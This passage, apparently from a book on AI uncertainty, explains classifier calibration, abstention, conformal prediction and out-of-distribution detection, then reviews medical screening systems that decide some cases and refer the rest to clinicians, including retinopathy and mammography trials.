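Handing over the whole case can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a situation in which the machine has one piece of evidence and the expert has another. Either piece alone gives only 50% accuracy, but together they determine the answer, so a system that combined them would always be right. Learning to defer cannot achieve this because it leaves each decision to either the machine or the expert.

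### What limits selective prediction

Even a perfect ordering of cases cannot make up for a weak model. If a model gets 30% of cases wrong and the target error rate is 1%, it can keep at most 71% of cases, which are the 70% it gets right and a few errors. *BARS* (2026) cites a related impossibility result for methods that make no assumptions about the distribution of the data. Any such method must abstain on a fixed share of cases when the overall error rate is above a certain level and coverage is constrained.

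Real systems also fall short of perfect ordering. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the selective classification gap is no larger than the sum of five terms. The remedies in this table are theirs, but the examples are only illustrative.

| Source of the gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | Doctors disagree about a blurred scan | Additional or repeated labels |
| A model too simple for the task | A small network misses faint tumours | A more powerful model |
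| Wrong ordering | Some wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones | Ensembles, or scores that use more of the model's internal information |
| Too few test cases | Three errors in 700 may be partly luck | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Scans arrive from a new hospital | Adapting the model to the new data |

Rabanser and Papernot tested whether correcting the confidence values narrows the gap, using three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. It reduced the expected calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Some corrections can make the ordering worse, such as rounding confidences into a few broad groups, which leaves the system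 unable to rank the cases within each group.

The experiments on distribution shift are the most worrying for high-risk uses. Rabanser and Papernot distorted images to varying degrees, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system that had not supplied its training data. At a given coverage, accuracy fell further below the ideal as the shift grew, because the cases the system kept were no longer reliably the easy ones. Rabanser and Papernot recommend combining abstention with a separate check for unfamiliar data, or with methods that still rank cases reliably by difficulty when the data change.

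## Tests of confidence in image classifiers

Chow's rule depends on the probability that a machine's answer is right. Neural-network image classifiers output a number with each answer that looks like this probability. Tests since 2017 have found that the number can be much too high or too low, and that engineers can often correct it with little effort. The correction may stop working when the classifier is given images unlike those used to make the correction.

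### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network gives each category a raw score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If zₖ is the raw score for category k, its probability is:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all categories j

Suppose a network gives a photograph scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The softmax function converts these scores into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.84. The formula does not ensure that answers with that confidence are right 84% of the time.

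Training can make a neural network overconfident. It adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. The penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by making the network more confident. This confidence carries over to new images, on which the network makes more mistakes.

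Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 categories. Late in training, it became more accurate at the expense of its probability estimates. Its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its log loss, which penalises giving the correct category a low probability, got worse. Deeper and wider networks were also worse calibrated, though the team does not claim to have proved the cause.

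### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues tested networks on six collections of images and four of text. Most had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10. These are some of the image results:

| Images | Network | ECE before correction | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
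| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| House numbers | ResNet-152 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than LeNet-5, a small design from the 1990s, but the ResNet's calibration error was more than three times as large.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. After training, engineers choose the T that gives the lowest average penalty on labelled images that the network has not trained on. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves the network unchanged. In the example, a T of 2 turns the scores into 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. A T below 1 would raise the confidence. The highest score stays the highest for any T, so the answers and the accuracy do not change.

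More elaborate corrections did no better on images. Matrix scaling, for example, has thousands of parameters when there are 100 categories, and it overfitted the small set of images used to tune it. This raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255.

### Ensembles and dropout

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of a single network. An ensemble, like the one suggested for the hiring tool, adds information by showing where several networks disagree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train each network on all the data, shuffled into a different order, and average the networks' probabilities for a new image. An older way to make the networks differ is to train each on a random resample of the data. But a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and the team found that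 resampling made performance worse.

Monte Carlo dropout produces varied answers from one network by switching off random units on each run. Dropout began as a training technique, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and average the results of many runs. They interpret this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average over all possible networks according to how well each fits the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation when the dropout rate is fixed in advance, because a Bayesian answer has to depend on the data. They think dropout is more plausibly an ensemble whose members share their weights.

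An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing and storage of a single network. Dropout needs no extra storage, but 50 runs per image take 50 times the computing, which could be a problem for a car that has to react quickly.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of plausible categories, and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard procedure:

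1. Set aside n labelled images that the network has not trained on.
2. Score each image as 1 minus the probability the network gave to its correct category.
3. Choose α, the share of lists that may miss the right answer. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new image, list every category with a probability of at least 1 − q.

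Suppose a network sorts skin lesions into moles, melanomas and warts. It lists the possible categories for each image, and a clinic accepts that 20% of lists may miss the right one. Nine labelled images each get a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct category. In ascending order, the scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The threshold q is the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70, so the list for a new image includes every category with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

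| New image | Mole | Melanoma | Wart | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Mole |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Mole, melanoma |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | All three |

The guarantee comes from counting. Together with the nine old images, a new one makes ten, and its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and in that case the list includes the right category. (Nine images keep the arithmetic simple. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500.)

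This argument requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The guarantee holds regardless of the network's quality, but a bad network's lists will be too long to be useful.

The guarantee is also an average over all images, and a clinic that referred only the longer lists to a doctor could misread it. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images get a list with one category and 80 of those lists are wrong, while 20 of the other 500 lists miss the right answer. Overall, 90% of the lists contain the right answer, as guaranteed, but 16% of the answers that no doctor checks are wrong. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also notes that the average guarantee does not extend to particular groups of patients.

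Exchangeability is easy to break in a hospital. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar data but failed when the researchers changed only how common each category was. An outbreak could change the mix of categories in the same way. If a hospital knows the new mix in advance, it can reweight the labelled images to match. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests methods for when the mix is unknown. One of them, designed for the worst case, met the guarantee in every test environment, but its lists contained the right answer far more often than required, which usually means they were longer than necessary. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also recovered some of the lost coverage, but with longer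 lists.

### Confidence on distorted images

Temperature scaling also relies on the images used to choose T resembling future images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE over the distorted test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

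| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Temperature scaling still helped on average, but much less than on clean images. Ensembles performed best, especially where distortion worsened results most. Single networks with twice as many filters in each layer were no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

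The team found much the same pattern in text and in predictions of advertisement clicks. In the advertising test, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Handwritten digits were an exception, where a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference did best. This method was hard to get working on larger problems.

### Tests of newer vision models

The warning about overconfidence is partly out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 study, linked newer designs to better calibration. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) then found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that a later generation was underconfident. On ImageNet, the ConvNeXt network was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the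 ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer.

Under-confidence is usually safer than over-confidence, since it leads to unnecessary referrals instead of missed errors. Distortion lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so a network that is initially under-confident can become better calibrated as the images get worse. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the ECE of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

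But correcting the under-confidence can undo this benefit. At the strongest level of distortion, one newer model, EVA, had an ECE 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. This is probably because a temperature chosen on clean images raises the network's confidence, which worsens calibration once accuracy has dropped.

These findings did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained several network designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. When they distorted the skin images, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, even in the newer designs. The researchers suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from prior training on vast numbers of similar pictures, not from the networks' design.

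A test on brain scans supports measuring each system separately. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 were slightly underconfident. An average temperature of 0.62 cut their ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02. A hospital that chose a temperature above 1 because it assumed its ResNet was overconfident, as in 2017, would have increased the error.

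*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest recent evidence on realistic changes in data. It covers 420 models trained for eight tasks, including classifying mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples stained in different ways. Models adapted from foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles improved calibration further, and the best results came from ensembles of adapted models, with temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging their predictions.

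Choosing the temperature on a mixture of ordinary labelled images and unrelated pictures of textures, about one texture for every ten ordinary images, helped single networks but often harmed ensembles. Better calibration on changed images often meant worse calibration on familiar ones, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

All these comparisons rely on the ECE, which, according to earlier research cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), tends to understate miscalibration because it groups predictions. If half the predictions in a group are over-confident and the other half equally under-confident, the errors cancel out. Hekler and colleagues also checked their results with the Brier score and reached the same conclusions.

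### Images from outside the known categories

A blurred photo of a cat can be out of distribution even though the classifier was trained to recognise cats. An image is out of distribution in a stronger sense when it belongs to none of the classifier's categories, as with the tumour type that was missing from training.

Networks can assign very high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores change linearly with the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where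 the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. With two categories, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

Under a very mild condition, this happens in almost every direction. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, because a large enough input offsets any fixed temperature T. A referral threshold does not catch these inputs either, because they get the highest confidence. The proof does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but experiments show a similar weakness. When Ovadia and colleagues tested digit classifiers on images that were not digits, most methods gave confident answers. In a test with bacterial DNA, the networks were trained on 10 classes and tested on those plus 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 0.9 confidence were right.

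The simplest detector flags any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) showed that this works to some extent, because unfamiliar images tend to get lower confidence than familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that widens this difference by rescaling the classifier's outputs with a temperature parameter and altering each image slightly to raise confidence. In one comparison where both detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, the simple one also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar images, while ODIN accepted 4.3%.

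Another approach is to add random noise images to the training. Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, then trained the network to assign every class equal probability for that version. This also lowered the network's confidence on real photographs of unfamiliar things and had little effect on its ordinary accuracy.

A good detector must also avoid rejecting too many images. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images of known tumours will look different, but the classifier should still handle them if it can. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, therefore includes tests that mix new categories with familiar ones in an altered style. *OODBench* (2026), a test with 40,000 pairs of objects and categories, found that recent models that combine vision and language still do notably worse on unusual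 examples, even of common things.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

If a classifier can choose from the right categories, abstaining when its confidence is low will normally raise its average accuracy, but accuracy for some groups may improve little or even fall. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

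One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the people nobody has diagnosed or treated. It may also classify these patients as healthy with high confidence, because their X-rays show no tube.

These invented figures show how the average can hide the problem:

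| | Patients | Correct with no abstention | Cases kept | Correct among cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid without a tube | 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| All other patients | 900 | 810 (90%) | 700 | 686 (98%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 750 | 701 (93%) |

Abstention removes the cases where the network's confidence is low. The confident predictions that remain are mostly wrong for patients with fluid but no tube and mostly correct for the other patients.

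Jones and colleagues analyse the effect of abstention using the margin, which equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. They proved that, for certain symmetric distributions of the margin, including bell curves, a group's accuracy on the remaining cases rises steadily as the system abstains more if it was above 50% before any abstention, and falls steadily if it was below 50%.

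The worst-off group's accuracy fell in a test on hair colour in photographs of celebrities. In the X-ray test, it rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others. In a test on text, every group's accuracy improved, but the gap between groups widened. When the system answered only half of the cases, the worst-off group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

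Groups can also differ in how often the system abstains. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often highest for people who are under-represented in the training data, so they may be referred more often. Referral to a specialist may be better for them than an automatic answer if the review is prompt, but worse if they have to wait weeks for it.

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy, which was to reduce the gaps between groups before adding abstention. They trained models with group DRO, which minimises the error penalty for the worst-performing group instead of the average penalty. With these models, abstention improved the worst group's accuracy on all five collections, though small gaps remained in two. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, which developers may not have recorded. For small subgroups, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026)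 instead proposes using evidence from the broader groups they belong to, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, an assessor should check accuracy and coverage separately for each group, because the overall risk-coverage curve can look excellent even when the model does worse on one group. A provider could also abuse abstention by training a model to report artificially low confidence for people the provider does not want to serve. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proposes calibration checks and cryptographic proofs to counter this.

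## Medical screening: deciding some images and referring the rest

Screening programmes examine large numbers of people who feel well, and most of the images are normal. Specialists are scarce, so a system that could decide even just the clear cases would save them a great deal of work. Eye and breast screening programmes have both tried this. Their systems select cases for human review in different ways, only some of which use an estimate of the system's own uncertainty.

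### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States, where fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to detect the disease in primary care. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose without a clinician interpreting the image. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

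An operator on the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the four photographs show the correct part of the retina and whether their focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the area shown or the image quality, and tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try up to three more times.

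Once the photographs pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines these findings into a single result for the patient. The system reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the image quality is insufficient.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested this procedure at 10 US primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them without seeing the system's output. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand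 and denied the company access to it until the end.

The targets, which the team had discussed with the FDA in advance, were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The formal statistical test was less demanding, requiring only evidence that the true figures were above 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the 85% target.

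Of the 852 patients with a completed expert grading, 819 (96.1%) had usable images. Almost a quarter of patients needed the eye drops. The raw counts were:

| Final output | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 238 | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 581 | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 33 | 10 | 23 |

(The published specificity is slightly higher than these counts give because it corrects for the extra high-risk patients the team recruited.)

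If the clinic refers everyone with unusable images, it will refer the 10 patients with the disease in the bottom row, but not the 25 the system missed, whose photographs all passed the quality check. The output does not distinguish these 25 from the other 556 people with a negative result. Most of the 25 had less severe disease, since the system found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

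The system also checks for only one condition, so a negative result does not mean that the eye is healthy. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result.

The trial gives some reason to check which patients get no result. It could not fully analyse 73 patients, either because the system rejected their images or because the expert grading was incomplete. Of these patients, 48% had cloudy lenses or lenses that the experts could not grade, compared with 10% of the others, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. Abràmoff and colleagues report only the difference in lenses as statistically significant, but a simple test comparing Black patients with everyone else also finds a significant difference. Incomplete expert grading accounted for more than half of the 73, so this difference does not show that the quality check works less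 well for Black patients. An assessor would need the rejection rate for each group to find out.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's system for the same disease also rejects poor photographs, and it did so much more often in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics using the system there, and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses normally sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to 10 weeks for an answer. The system could in principle give one in less than 10 minutes.

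*Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that more than a fifth of the images failed the quality threshold. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease and the appointment was unnecessary. Some wasted time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours. Another nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own. At a rejection rate of one in five, she would have had to send about 200 of them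 away without a result.

During the study, the researchers began having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the medical records, instead of referring these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a journey, a lost day of work and needless worry. In terms of Chow's rule for character recognition, this made each referral less burdensome but left the threshold the same.

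The system's diagnoses compared well with those of retina specialists in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme. The system's negative results were right 95.5% of the time and its positive results 79.2% of the time, against 92.4% and 75.6% for the specialists. These figures don't show how many patients might have to travel because of a dark photograph.

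The problem also occurs outside Thailand. MDedge reported a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures at the primary care sites, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. The 96.1% in the American trial therefore depends on the retries, the eye drops and the operators' training as well as the software.

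### Decision referral in breast screening

In Germany, as in many other countries, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram, and a conference settles the doubtful cases. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, propose a way to share the work of one of these two readers, which they call decision referral. A neural network gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of cancer. Two thresholds then determine what happens:

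- Below the lower threshold, the system classifies the examination as normal.
- Between the thresholds, the radiologist decides without seeing the system's opinion.
- Above the upper threshold, the radiologist also reads the images first. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, a "safety net" warns that the system disagrees.

The data came from almost 1.2 million examinations of 453,104 women at eight German screening sites between 2007 and 2020. The team developed the system on data from six sites. The stricter test used 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 normal ones from the other two. Cancer was far more common in this test set than in real screening, so the team weighted the results to correct for that.

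The table compares a single radiologist, the system working alone and three settings of decision referral at the two new sites. The last column gives the share of examinations that the system correctly classified as normal.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly classified as normal by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| System alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
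| Decision referral, cautious | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, bold | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The system did worse than the radiologist when it had to decide every case, but with decision referral at the main setting, the two together did better than the radiologist alone on both measures. Suppose 10,000 women attend and 60 have cancer. The radiologist alone would find about 52 of the cancers and raise about 660 false alarms. With decision referral, the radiologist and system would find 54 cancers and raise 570 false alarms, and the system would decide more than 6,000 examinations without the radiologist.

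In the main setting, the gain comes from examinations with very low and very high scores. The team chose the lower threshold so that about 3% of cancers would fall below it, and the radiologist might have missed some of those anyway. The safety net more than made up for this loss by catching cancers that the first reader had missed and the second had found. The system also raised no false alarms among the many women it cleared. This works only because the system was more accurate than the radiologists on examinations with extreme scores, which Leibig and colleagues confirmed for the main setting. The bold setting cleared more women but found no more cancers than the radiologist.

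The study was retrospective, and two of its features favour the system. The data included only cancers that the original two radiologists had found, so if the system cleared a woman whose cancer both had missed, the error would not count. A sensitivity of 87.2% therefore means that one radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two had found together. The simulation also treated the system's confident classifications as final. In practice, a radiologist would see a prefilled normal report or a warning and could wrongly accept or reject it. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study and employed four of its six authors.

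### CoDoC

CoDoC, from Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) at Google, takes an existing AI system and learns when to use a clinician's opinion instead. It needs the system's scores, the clinicians' past opinions and the true outcomes, but not the images. For each range of scores, it calculates whether the system or the clinicians were right more often.

Suppose that among old cases with scores from 0 to 0.1, the system was right 99.7% of the time and the clinicians 99.4%. Among those with scores from 0.3 to 0.6, the system was right 70% of the time and the clinicians 85%. CoDoC would let the system decide new cases in the first range and refer those in the second to a clinician. This is a simple form of learning to defer in which the AI system never changes.

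Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from a British screening programme. The test was retrospective, like that of decision referral, so nobody had to act on the result. Compared with the usual procedure, in which two readers see every image and a further opinion settles disagreements, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% and the clinicians' workload by 66% at the same rate of missed cancers.

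The approach depends on clinicians and machines making different mistakes, because choosing between them achieves little if both struggle with the same scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver scarring. A combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%, depending on the test set.

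### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and provided the radiologists with decision support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

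Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next scheduled round. The rate of these cancers matters because a programme could raise its detection rate just by finding more harmless tumours, which would not help women with dangerous ones.

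| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for further tests* | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives* | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*From an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim figures, and HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading* (2026) gives the interval-cancer rates. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and reports a 44% reduction in reading work. The largest possible reduction would be about 50%, if one radiologist read every image.

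Unlike the German simulation, this trial counts interval cancers as missed. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, a sensitivity of 80.5% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55)).

There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, about 82 women against 93, a difference that chance could explain. The trial set out to show that the rate with AI was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and it succeeded. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a 27% reduction in a group of invasive interval cancers that tend to be more aggressive, which is encouraging but rests on even fewer cases. Most of the additional cancers that screening found were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so they do not look like harmless tumours.

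MASAI showed that a second radiologist is often unnecessary when software chooses which examinations still get one. At least one radiologist looked at every examination, so MASAI did not test whether software can decide alone.

The choice also depends on the version of the software. In Norwegian data, version 1.7, which the Swedish MASAI trial used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the trial's rule, more than half of the women with these cancers would have had a single reader. Some of the tumours may not have been visible yet, but the score does not identify everyone whose normal result will turn out to be wrong.

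### Image quality, disease risk and uncertainty

These systems measure different things, although developers sometimes describe all of them as knowing when to ask for help. An image-quality check assesses whether the picture is good enough to read. A disease-risk score estimates how likely the patient is to be ill. An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely the system's own answer is to be wrong.

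| System | What it uses to choose cases for people | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Image quality, then its own diagnosis | An eye specialist, if the photographs are unusable or show disease |
| Google's system in Thailand | Image quality, then its own diagnosis | An eye specialist, later in the study after a check of rejected images |
| Decision referral | Disease-risk score, which doubles as a confidence score | A radiologist, unless the score is very low |
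| CoDoC | Disease-risk score and past accuracy at that score | A clinician, in score ranges where clinicians did better |
| MASAI | Disease-risk score | One radiologist, or two if the score is 10 |

A risk score can also measure confidence. If a system correctly puts a woman's risk of cancer at 2%, the verdict "normal" has a 98% chance of being right, while a score near 50% means either verdict could easily be wrong. Decision referral uses the score this way, whereas MASAI gives the most attention to the women with the highest risk, not those whose results are most doubtful.

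The substitution fails when the score is unreliable, which may happen with a type of breast implant that was absent from the training data. A sharp mammogram of a breast with that implant would pass the quality check and could get a very low cancer score, so neither measure would flag the image.

At the Radiological Society of North America's conference in late 2026, researchers presented a system that reads mammograms and separately estimates how reliable each reading is, with the aim of reducing radiologists' automation bias. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the system's sensitivity was 93% and that 94.6% of its negative results were correct. The second figure would be poor in ordinary screening, where more than 99% of women have no cancer. The test images must have included a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening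 does, so we can't yet infer much from these results about how the system would perform there.

### Normal images that no doctor reads

Eye screening is well ahead of breast screening in letting software clear patients on its own. The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, LumineticsCore's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the diagnoses, which is rare. It has since tested a successor, LumineticsGo, with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes LumineticsGo's quality check, which is essentially the same as the original's. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports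 three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

For the English eye screening programme, researchers evaluated a more cautious arrangement on 20,258 consecutive screening episodes. In this arrangement, software replaces the first human grader, and people assess every case in which it finds disease and a random 10% of the cases it clears. The evaluation found that this could be cost-effective, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

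The random check can find errors that the software makes with high confidence. Suppose the software clears 10,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them, always with high confidence. Referring only low-confidence cases would find none of these errors, while checking a random 1,000 of the cleared patients would find about five. That would not help the other 45 or so patients, but it would show the programme that there is a problem and roughly how large it is.

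The largest breast screening trials still keep a radiologist involved. England began one at 30 sites in November 2026 (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will enrol 700,000 women and test whether software can replace the second of the two people who read each mammogram, which would leave one human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026).

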